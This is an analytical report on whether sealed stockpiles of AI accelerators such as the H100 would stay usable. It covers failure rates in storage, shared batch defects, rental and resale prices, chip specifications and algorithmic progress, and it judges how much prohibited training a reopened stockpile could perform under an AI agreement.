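*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes that the stock of computing hardware depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. Applied to a sealed stockpile, that rate would leave about 5 percent after ten years.

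GATE's appendix gives 2.8 years as the average time Titan's GPUs lasted before failing. GATE uses the inverse of this number as its annual failure rate, rounding it to 0.3 although it is closer to 0.36. This method works only if 2.8 years is the average life of all the GPUs, including those that had not failed when observation ended, but it appears to be the average for only the GPUs that failed.

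A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 100 GPUs enter service, ten fail at an average age of 2.8 years, and the other 90 are still working after six years. The correct rate divides the failures by all the time in service:

10 / (10 × 2.8 + 90 × 6) ≈ 1.8 percent a year

Inverting 2.8 years would give a failure rate of 36 percent a year. Titan's totals are also too low for a rate near that. At 0.3 failures per GPU per year, more than 100,000 GPU-years should have produced about 30,000 failures, but the older batch had 4,220 and the newer one had few.

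*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculates that hardware would last 3.7 years on average even if every failure in its data were catastrophic, and concludes that failures matter little compared with improvements in newer chips. It also notes that Nvidia's warranty covers defects and failed components.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, GATE's figure would not measure how often accelerators fail in storage, because most of Titan's failures came from a defect that developed in powered, warm machines. The K20X also used ordinary graphics memory beside the chip, not HBM, so its record is not evidence of how stacked memory ages.

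### Three scenarios for a sealed stockpile

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for accelerators in storage. The nearest figures are for simpler electronics. Among the old naval chips described earlier, the failures that storage might explain come to at most about 0.9 percent a year. The reliability handbook's rule is that dormant chips fail a fifth as often as chips in air-conditioned service. Applying that rule to Titan's average gives 0.8 percent a year, and applying it to Shilov's 9 percent gives 1.8 percent.

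That these numbers are close together is partly luck, but they still make an annual loss of around 1 percent more plausible than one of 30 percent. The scenarios below use 0.5, 2 and 10 percent, which are assumptions and not measurements. They count only accelerators lost for good, after technicians have made all the cheap repairs, and use the formula:

surviving share = (1 − annual loss)<sup>years</sup>

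| Assumed annual loss | Conditions it might represent | Left from 100,000 after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | Dry, undisturbed storage and no shared defect | 97,500 | 95,100 |
| 2 percent | Uneven storage, or packages more fragile than older chips | 90,400 | 81,700 |
| 10 percent | Damp or polluted air, or a serious defect in several batches | 59,000 | 34,900 |

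Even in the worst scenario, the accelerators that still worked after ten years could do the same training as the original stockpile in just under three times as long, if they had servers and a network.

If the chips fail independently, chance hardly affects these results. With a 2 percent loss, the number left after five years would typically vary by only about 100 either way. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the loss rate and the assumption that it stays constant. Titan's failure rate rose many times over after more than two years of reliable operation, so a stockpile that looks healthy after five years might not be after ten.

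### What would change the result

Wear before storage matters because the damage stays in the chip. On Summit, GPUs with heavier long-term use were more likely to have memory errors later. Position in the cabinet mattered on Titan, where GPUs at the top had spent years in warmer air than those at the bottom. An owner with service records could use them to predict which chips are most at risk.

Losses from handling depend on how many times the modules are moved, not on how long they are stored. If packing and unpacking each destroyed 1 percent of the modules, the combined loss would equal about four years of ageing in the best scenario but only one year in the middle scenario. Racks that stay in place avoid this loss, although technicians still disturb them when they drain the coolant or replace parts.

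Whether a weak part fails can depend on the air in the store. Wilcox and Gaynes, of the equipment maker Universal Instruments, explain that sulphur gases corrode the silver in ordinary thick-film resistors, and that these gases are common near some factories, farms and coal-fired power stations. The same reaction disabled Titan's GPUs while the machines were powered but, judging by the chemistry, an unsealed board in polluted air could also corrode with the power off. Sulphur-resistant resistors largely prevent this, but they aren't available in every type.

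How many faults can be repaired cheaply depends on the available spare parts. In a large stockpile, some of these can come from the broken servers. If 10 percent of servers had a dead power supply and 10 percent had a dead main board, with the two faults independent, only 81 percent would start at first. Technicians could raise that to 90 percent by moving good parts between broken servers, without buying anything.

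An owner with 100,000 loose modules and 200 test servers that hold eight modules each could test 1,600 at once. At two days per test, the whole stock would take about four months. Racks in a data centre can run their own tests in parallel if the building has enough power and cooling.

A short test will also miss some bad chips. The most troublesome occasionally calculate wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues needed several hours to several days to trace each of these faults. To solve this, they ran the same short training job repeatedly on a server, with all random variation removed, and looked for differences between the results.

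An owner in a hurry might skip much of the testing and accept more failures during training. Failures now waste less time than they used to. In ordinary training, all GPUs stop when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover each time, leaving 44 percent of the time for useful work. Their method lets the unaffected groups of GPUs continue while the failed group restarts, which raises the useful share to 80 percent. Cao and colleagues took the simpler precaution of installing 10 percent more GPUs than they needed.

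### Faults shared by a whole batch

The scenarios above assume that chips fail independently. But accelerators in a stockpile often come from a few production runs, have identical parts and firmware, and are exposed to the same air. One weakness can therefore affect thousands of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A server works only if it has every part it needs, so the scarcest part sets the limit:

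working servers = the smallest value, over all types of part, of (good parts available / parts needed per server)

If a part has failed in 10 percent of 10,000 servers, the other 9,000 can still run. A five-dollar valve that has failed in all 10,000 would stop every server and leave no working valves to take from other machines. All 10,000 may work once new valves arrive, so the fault would delay the restart by the full delivery time without reducing the share of servers that eventually work. A shared defect inside the accelerator package would be worse, because nobody could repair it and the entire batch might be lost.

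Shared faults have caused long delays even in machines with full-time engineers. Titan failed its acceptance test soon after it was installed because only 92 to 93 percent of jobs ran successfully, and the contract required 95 percent. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* attributes this to a solder problem on the main boards, which took several months of testing to find. The resistor fault took longer to find. Failures began to rise in mid-2015, engineers identified the cause only in late 2016, and replacement continued until July 2017. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so Oak Ridge could get enough GPUs for only about half the machine.

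Software faults are usually quicker to fix. In Meta's fleet of network cards, ordinary hardware failures settled at 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 servers a month. A problem with starting servers over the network and an incompatibility with the switches in the racks affected far more machines. Meta took 6 to 10 weeks to resolve each problem, even though it wrote the firmware itself. In the 32,000-GPU training job, a firmware bug prevented solid-state drives from storing new data. An owner of stored chips that depended on a foreign manufacturer for firmware could wait much longer for a fix.

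Testing a small sample is a good way to find a defect shared by much of a batch. If a defect has disabled half of a batch, a test of ten randomly chosen modules has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one disabled module. The same test would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding a random fault that affects one module in 200. A stockpile of several designs from different suppliers would be less likely to fail all at once, but its owner would need separate spares, firmware and trained technicians for each design.

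## What market prices say about obsolescence

An accelerator that starts normally after storage may still have lost most of its value because better chips came out in the meantime. Since 2025, investors, academics and chip owners have argued about how fast this happens. They mostly cite a chip's accounting life, resale price or rental price, which can move in different directions.

### Accounting life, resale price and rent

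Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, for which the company records an expense of $10,000 a year. Extending the life to eight years halves the annual expense and raises reported profit, although the chip itself is unchanged. Large technology companies generally assume five or six years, which is their managers' forecast of how long the chips will be worth using.

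The resale price of the chip itself is hard to observe because large sales are rare. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that operators seldom dismantle or move an installed rack. Three companies that rent out chips (CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale) also have loan agreements that forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

Most of the data therefore concerns rent, the charge for using a chip for an hour. Rent normally also pays for the server, network, electricity and building. A buyer who plans to rent a chip out would value it at roughly:

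resale price ≈ sum over the remaining years of (yearly rent − yearly running cost), discounted for delay and risk

The same rent can support very different resale prices, depending on how long buyers expect it to last. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, is rented 80 percent of the time and costs 80 cents an hour to run. It earns about $9,500 a year after running costs. At a discount rate of 15 percent, it is worth about $21,600 to a buyer who expects three more years of these earnings, but only $8,200 to one who expects a single year.

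None of these figures measures the chips' physical condition. A chip that has failed earns no rent, so it drops out of a rental index without lowering it. A chip's withdrawal from the market doesn't show that it has worn out, either. According to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cloud companies stopped offering Nvidia's K80, P100 and V100 when the designs were seven to nine years old, but not because the chips had stopped working.

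### The 2025 case for rapid obsolescence

By 2025, Nvidia was releasing a new generation of chips about every year. Kshirsagar's estimate that chips last one to three years relied partly on the anonymous architect discussed earlier, but Kshirsagar's argument about competition was stronger. Nvidia's GB200 ran inference four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company that kept its H100s might be unable to match a rival's prices even if every chip still worked. Kshirsagar calculated that if Microsoft spent half of its annual AI budget of about $80 billion on hardware that lasted three years, the true cost would be about $13 billion a year, but Microsoft would report only $6.5 billion on a six-year schedule.

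Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, made a similar accusation in November 2025. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that he estimated the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice a common form of fraud.

Nvidia answered that older chips find new users, a reply Kshirsagar examined in a second post, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Kshirsagar argued that resale could justify a five- or six-year life only if there were enough buyers for older chips, each wave of old chips sold before the next arrived, and rental prices showed strong demand. Kshirsagar doubted all three. Most businesses rent their computing, and anyone who buys a used H100 needs a data centre to put it in, so the possible buyers are largely the companies trying to get rid of old chips themselves.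 When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used ones lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year, and Kshirsagar expected better chips to have the same effect on older ones.

Rents at the time supported this view. The hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 to about $2.50, and on 17 December 2025 the data company Silicon Data put it at $2.10, compared with $1.35 for an A100. Kshirsagar concluded that rents barely covered operating costs, and that H100s would become uneconomic "at any rental price" in data centres short of power once Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, was widely available.

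The claim about operating costs seems too strong. At roughly a kilowatt per H100 and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. Staff, space and networking add to that, but much of the $2.10 probably remained to pay for the chip. The A100's rent is also hard to reconcile with rapid obsolescence. It was 64 percent of the H100's, although the A100 performs only about a third as many 16-bit operations per second.

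### Older chips and lighter work

The opposing argument is that chips move to less demanding work as they age. A chip might first train the largest models, then switch to inference, and later do general scientific computing. Inference suits older chips because many models fit on a single server, and an operator can serve more users by adding servers. For this work, operators can use more old chips in place of fewer new ones.

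Ma reports that the research firm Alpine Macro expected inference to grow much faster than training, and believed that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The firm also expected Chinese buyers to want older chips, including through the black market. Memory may be another reason for the A100's high rent. Inference speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read data from memory, and the 80-gigabyte A100 does this about 60 percent as fast as the H100.

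Some figures from 2026 support the argument more directly. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* uses rents and measured speeds to estimate the cost of generating a million output tokens, or word fragments. With every chip fully busy, the cost for gpt-oss-120b, a model that uses only a small part of its network for each token, was 12 cents on an A100, 27 cents on an H100 and 15 cents on the newer B200. For an older model that uses its whole network for each token, the cost was 28 cents on the A100, 26 cents on the H100 and 16 cents on the B200.

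The A100's lead on gpt-oss-120b is less certain than it looks, because the A100 and H100 speeds came from different software setups and the A100's figure for the older model is an estimate. Ornn also sells price data. But the A100 can stay in use without being the cheapest chip if there is enough work that can tolerate slower answers, such as overnight testing or agents that run for hours.

### What rents did next

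SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These prices come from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual transactions. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data and arranges rentals, so it benefits from an active market, but other measures of rental prices also rose later in the year.

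The rows in the table cover different kinds of rental, so they should not be read as one series. A spot price is the current rate for capacity available immediately. A contract price applies for months or years, and an advertised price may be one that nobody pays. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's hourly cloud rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed rentals with advertised rates. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, gives Silicon Data's index.

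| Date | Type of H100 price | Dollars per hour | Change in the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One-year contracts, from a survey | 2.35 | Up 38 percent since October 2025 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn's hourly cloud rate | 3.28 | Up 22 percent in a month |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals at specialised cloud companies | 2.74 | Up 4.6 percent in 30 days |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median of 36 advertised rates, provisional | 3.53 | Not given |
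| Reported 22 November 2026 | Silicon Data's rental index | About 3.11 | Up nearly 60 percent in a year |

In mid-October, the median advertised price was 29 percent above the index of completed rentals, so combining the two into one series would show a price jump that never happened. Spot prices also swing widely. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that the hourly price of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, fell from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May 2026.

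The price of the A100 also rose, six years after its launch. Ornn's spot index for the chip increased 20 percent between March and September 2026. Over the same months, the share of listed A100s that had a customer rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though cloud companies listed 13 percent more of them.

In August, CoreWeave announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029, and its finance chief and chief executive both mention the contract in the transcript of the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The finance chief calls the price attractive, but neither executive gives the price or the number of chips. The contract will end nine years after the A100's launch in 2020. Tom's Hardware counts those nine years from deployment in the headline of *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, but CoreWeave may have installed these chips after the launch.

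One contract of unknown size is weak evidence about A100s in general. CoreWeave's broader price rises are stronger evidence. The company raised prices by about 25 percent across its range in July, and in November its chief executive said that prices for the A100 and H100 generations had risen 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. However, its finance chief had said in August that only a very limited part of the fleet was up for renewal. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For*, reports that more than 130,000 of the company's GPUs will come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028, which will be a larger test.

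The prediction that Blackwell would make H100s uneconomic was wrong for 2026, but the broader dispute is not over. Silicon Data's index was still below its starting level of September 2024, and part of the rise in rents may reflect tighter credit. The financial website ZeroHedge suggests that some would-be buyers had to rent because lenders had become less willing to lend against chips. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, correctly treats the higher rents as evidence against Burry, but Rajgopal points out that a chip can stay in use without earning enough to justify what its owner paid.

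### Why an old chip can gain value

A chip's rent depends on how much useful work it does and on what customers will pay for that work:

rent ≈ useful work per hour × price of a unit of work

Suppose an old chip does one unit of work an hour and a new chip does four. If a unit of work costs $1, the old chip rents for $1 an hour and the new one for $4. If demand then grows faster than supply and the price of a unit rises to $1.50, the old chip rents for $1.50 and the new one for $6. The old chip's rent has risen 50 percent, even though it still does a quarter as much work as the new one. Obsolescence lowers rents when new chips add so much capacity that the price of work falls.

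The rents of September 2026 roughly fit this description. Ornn's rate for the H100 was 49 percent of its rate for the B200, and the H100 has about 44 percent of the B200's 16-bit speed. Blackwell chips had been on the market for well over a year by then, but customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply. SemiAnalysis adds that a steep rise in memory prices early in the year led manufacturers to charge more for servers, so some operators postponed new data centres. The delays made existing H100s more valuable.

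Customers also paid a premium for capacity they could use immediately. At Nebius, another company that rents out chips, contracts of three to six months brought in more than $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with more than $20 million for ordinary contracts, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 龙, *“AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲*. The owner of a sealed chip could earn this premium only if they could restart it before the shortage ended.

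Ornn's analysts' estimates for longer contracts imply that high rents will not last. They put rent in the fourth and fifth years of a five-year contract at 74 percent of the current one-month rate for the A100, 47 percent for the H100 and 31 percent for the B200. These are not offers that a customer could accept, and they combine obsolescence with the expected end of the shortage. That may be why the newest chip, the B200, has the steepest decline.

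### When electricity is the limit

An operator with spare power can profitably run an old chip as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. If the building has no power to spare, every old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use. The operator then has to compare income per kilowatt:

income per kilowatt-hour = rent per chip-hour / kilowatts per chip

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s about 14. At Ornn's September rates of $3.28 and $6.75 per chip-hour, the H100s would bring in $2.62 per kilowatt-hour and the B200s $3.86. Replacing the H100s with B200s would therefore add about $10,800 in annual revenue per kilowatt. If each B200 and its share of the server cost $50,000, the operator would recover that cost in a little over two and a half years, as long as rents held and every chip stayed rented.

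Supply also affects whether the operator makes the exchange. In early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so many owners of H100s could not have replaced them quickly. Newer racks may also need liquid cooling or stronger floors that an old building lacks. In those conditions, a shortage of power protects old chips already installed, because it delays the new data centres that would compete with them. Once new chips are plentiful and fit the available buildings, the same shortage leads operators to replace old ones, whose price can then fall quickly even if demand for computing is still growing.

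Loose modules in a warehouse would lose value first, because a buyer would have to power them with electricity that newer chips could use. An installed rack of the same age comes with a power connection, and its rent partly reflects that connection's value.

### What the price of a sealed chip measures

These prices measure what the owner of a stockpile gives up. Under the earlier assumptions for a single H100, sealing 100,000 of them would cost their owner about $950 million a year in lost income, net of running costs. Destroying them would cost the same income plus the chips' value at the end of storage and their hedge value. As obsolescence lowers the chips' final price, the extra cost of destroying them instead of storing them shrinks.

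The danger from a reserve of accelerators depends on its absolute computing capacity, which prices do not measure. Contract rents for H100s rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, but a reserve of H100s was no more capable of a prohibited training run in March than in October.

An agreement would also change prices. Suppose permitted work needed 12 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. If all 20.2 million stayed in service, 8.2 million would sit idle, and rents could fall close to running costs. If the parties sealed 10 million, the remaining 10.2 million would be too few and rents would rise. Halting production of new chips would also stop old ones from falling further behind. Prices from 2026, when companies were buying as many chips as they could get, are therefore a poor guide to prices under a treaty, and a price collapse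 after signing would not show that the surplus chips had become harmless.

Prices are more useful for judging how tempting it would be to steal or secretly sell stored chips. If an H100 sold for $20,000, a crate of 50 modules would be worth $1 million, and a government cut off from legal supplies might pay several times as much. Custodians would need to count individual modules often when computing is scarce, even if no signatory intends to break out of the agreement.

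## What an old chip can still do as chips and algorithms change

What a sealed H100 could do after some years depends on its speed, its memory, its connections to other chips and the electricity it needs for each operation. Newer chips are better in all these respects, but by very different amounts, and an owner can make up for some of the differences by using more old chips. The old chip's usefulness also depends on whether new chips keep arriving and whether researchers find ways to train the same model with fewer operations.

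### Four generations of accelerators

Nvidia's newest accelerator on the market is Rubin, sold in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 called the Vera Rubin NVL72. It earned the company $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

The Rubin figures in the table are from Nvidia's product page. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the memory figures for the H100 and B200, and GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* gives those for the A100.

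| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point operations (trillions per second) | None | None | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 180 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
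| Link speed to nearby accelerators (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Accelerators usually joined at that speed | 8 | 8 | 8 or 72 | 72 |
| Power, including the building (kilowatts per chip) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation (trillionths of a joule) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Energy per 8-bit operation (trillionths of a joule) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

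Some of these numbers are less certain than they look. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that Nvidia promised memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second when it presented Rubin in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gave the link speed as 3.6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 terabytes per second for the memory and 3 for the link.

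The energy figures are also approximate. They come from dividing power by speed:

energy per operation = power / operations per second

Epoch AI lists a rated power of 400 watts for the A100 and 700 for the H100. The B200 is rated at about 1,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so the table doubles these ratings. For Rubin, Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can house 40,000 accelerators. The same site could hold about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The Rubins would perform 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations as the H100s and five times as many 8-bit operations.

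How far the H100 has fallen behind therefore depends on the number format. With fewer bits, a chip represents each number less precisely but can process more numbers at once. One Rubin does the 16-bit work of four H100s and the 8-bit work of nearly nine. Training in fewer bits takes more care, because rounding errors can build up and spoil the model. But Epoch AI understands that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

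The choice of precision also affects the unit of measurement. Epoch AI measures H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, so one Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s, compared with 4.0 in the 16-bit unit used here for the stockpile. An A100 counts as 0.32 in both units. Switching to Epoch AI's unit would therefore more than double the measured size of a fleet of Rubins but would not change that of a stockpile of A100s or H100s.

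The gap between old and new chips is probably widest in inference. Nvidia projects that, for one model with long inputs, a Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Inference also relies heavily on memory and the links between chips, which have improved along with arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

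### Gaps that more chips can fill

Old chips can make up for slower arithmetic if enough of them work together. A reserve of 100,000 H100s matches the speed of about 24,700 Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic and about 11,300 in 8-bit. If the Rubins trained in a 4-bit format and the H100s had to use 8 bits, the reserve would match only about 5,700 Rubins. About four H100s hold as much data in memory as one Rubin, and about six can read as much from memory per second.

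The substitution works almost perfectly for running many small experiments, as it does for inference. Training a single large model is harder to divide. In the commonest method, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. They then combine their corrections to the model before any group can begin the next step. The length of a run is roughly:

time = number of steps × (calculation time per step + exchange time per step)

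Extra accelerators shorten the calculation by sharing out the examples. They can't shorten the exchange in the same way, and they reduce the number of steps only up to a point, because beyond a certain number of examples per step, further examples hardly improve the correction. A developer with slower chips needs more of them to finish in the same time, and so reaches this limit sooner.

Link speed is the other difficulty. Four H100s have a combined link speed of 3,600 gigabytes per second, slightly more than one Rubin, but when they share work that would fit on one Rubin, they have to exchange data that would otherwise stay on the chip. An H100 server usually joins only eight accelerators at full speed, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a Rubin rack joins 72, with 20.7 terabytes. A model too large for one H100 server has to be spread over several, and the network between servers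 commonly gives each H100 about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, a ninth of its link speed inside the server.

These limits make a large H100 cluster less efficient, but it can still train models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model under the same link and memory limits that a reopened stockpile of H100s would have. An owner who could choose the model's design would also pick one that suits the hardware.

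It is harder to answer a single user quickly with old chips. A model normally writes one token at a time, and for each one the accelerators have to read the relevant parts of the model from memory. Splitting the model over more chips shortens the reading, until the time spent exchanging results outweighs the gain. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of GPU, but that latency, the wait before the first data arrive, has not improved at all, so that part of the delay is the same for old and new chips.

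The H100's lower energy efficiency matters more when many chips are used. At full load, 100,000 H100s and the building that houses them would draw about 140 megawatts. Rubins doing the same work would need 62 megawatts in 16-bit arithmetic and 28 in 8-bit. Over a 100-day run, the H100s would use about 336 gigawatt-hours, which costs $34 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $19 million more than Rubins running in 16-bit. A cloud company competing on price would pay that extra cost every few months, but a government making a single prohibited run could easily afford it, as long as it had a site with a 140-megawatt supply.

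The old chips' absolute capacity remains large by past standards. The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 117 days. Scher and colleagues give about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, the model in the earlier cost comparison. A hundredth of the stockpile, 1,000 H100s, could repeat that training in the same time.

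### How long designs stay in frontier training

Another way to judge an old chip is by when developers stop training their largest models on chips of its design. Epoch AI defines a chip's frontier lifespan as the time from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. Epoch counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published.

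Epoch AI combined its databases of models and chips and found 149 frontier models trained on 14 commercial chip designs. It excluded any design used for a frontier model within the previous seven months, because developers might still train frontier models on it. Among designs from the V100 onwards, 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were seven months or less.

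| Group | Designs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Frontier models, before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| All notable models, V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

The third row has the lower median, although its standard is easier to meet, because it covers more kinds of chips. Many of the additional ones were never popular, so developers soon stopped using them. Epoch AI prefers the first row because the newer designs each trained 9.3 frontier models on average, compared with 2.1 for the older ones.

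The median is rough because it rests on only five designs. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Epoch AI also could not establish the hardware behind nine frontier models that might have changed the result. Excluding designs still in use makes the lifespans too short, because it leaves only those that have ended. GATE's reading of the Titan data makes a similar mistake. The error here is probably small. The exclusion removed two of the 14 designs, and if both are recent and outlast the other five, the median will rise to between 3.9 and 4.5 years.

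The frontier lifespan describes what developers chose when they had newer chips available. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on more than 500 machines, finds that the computation used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. It attributes this growth mainly to larger machines, some with over 100,000 chips. At that rate, the computation needed to stay among the largest models rises about 245-fold in 3.9 years, so a design can leave the top ten without having become any slower.

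Old chips such as the A100 can still be used for large training runs. At 35 percent of their rated speed, 25,000 A100s would perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A run of that size would no longer be at the frontier, but it would be about 20 times the draft treaty's limit.

Frontier developers also still rent older machines when they are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI opened in 2024, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic may use it mostly for inference, so the deal doesn't extend the frontier lifespan of its chips, but it shows that a leading developer can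 have a lot of useful work for them.

### If new chips keep arriving

Suppose that an agreement seals some accelerators but lets the permitted fleet grow. The sealed share is the stockpile's part of all working computing capacity:

sealed share = sealed capacity / (sealed capacity + permitted capacity)

If the stockpile and the permitted fleet start equal and the fleet doubles every year, the stockpile's share of their combined total after n years is 1 / (1 + 2<sup>n</sup>). That share falls from 50 percent to 3 percent in five years, even if the stockpile loses nothing. A physical loss of 2 percent a year would lower the final figure only from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

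Actual growth has been faster than a yearly doubling. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and tripled in 2025, when cumulative sales reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Its latest figure, from November 2026, is the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity mentioned above. These totals include retired chips, but capacity is growing so fast that old chips hardly affect them.

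| Years | Share if the fleet doubles yearly | Share if it grows 2.6-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent | 28 percent |
| 2 | 20 percent | 13 percent |
| 3 | 11 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 4 | 5.9 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 5 | 3.0 percent | 0.8 percent |

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Broadcom alone adds the capacity of 100,000 H100s in less than five days. Colossus 1 held the record for computing capacity at a single site in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. On that trend, the largest site in December 2026 would have about 14 times the capacity of a stockpile of 100,000 H100s.

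Extending this growth for another five years is a strong assumption. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The growth also depends on spending, which has increased by about 70 percent a year at the largest cloud companies and was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that continued but spending stayed level, a fleet that had been growing 2.6-fold a year would become about eight times as large in five years, and the sealed share would fall to 11 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

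An agreement to limit AI would probably slow the permitted fleet's growth further. Rapid growth is more plausible outside the agreement or after it has collapsed, which is when an owner would want the stockpile as a hedge. The stockpile's falling share is a good measure of how much that hedge has weakened against a rival with new chips, but not of how dangerous the stockpile is.

### If production stops but algorithms improve

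Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given AI capability. Better network designs, cleaner data and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data all contribute. None of these requires a new chip, so research done while a stockpile is sealed can make its chips more useful.

At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use, a given capability would take 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times fewer operations after five years. The stockpile's effective work, measured by what it could have done with the methods available at the time of sealing, changes with both research and ageing:

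effective work after t years = original work × [(1 − annual loss) × annual gain]<sup>t</sup>

With a 2 percent annual loss, about 90 percent of the chips survive five years. The stockpile could then do about 220 times its original effective work (0.904 × 243). Even with the 10 percent annual loss assumed earlier for damp air or a serious defect, it could do 143 times its original work.

For ageing to cancel the gain, the two factors inside the square brackets would have to multiply to one:

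annual loss needed = 1 − 1 / annual gain

At a threefold gain, two-thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail every year, leaving 412 of 100,000 after five years. No evidence on stored electronics suggests losses near that level.

The size of the gain is much less certain than this arithmetic implies. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared language models published from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 per year, which Scher and colleagues round to 3. Over five years, that rounding raises the estimated gain from a factor of 181 to 243.

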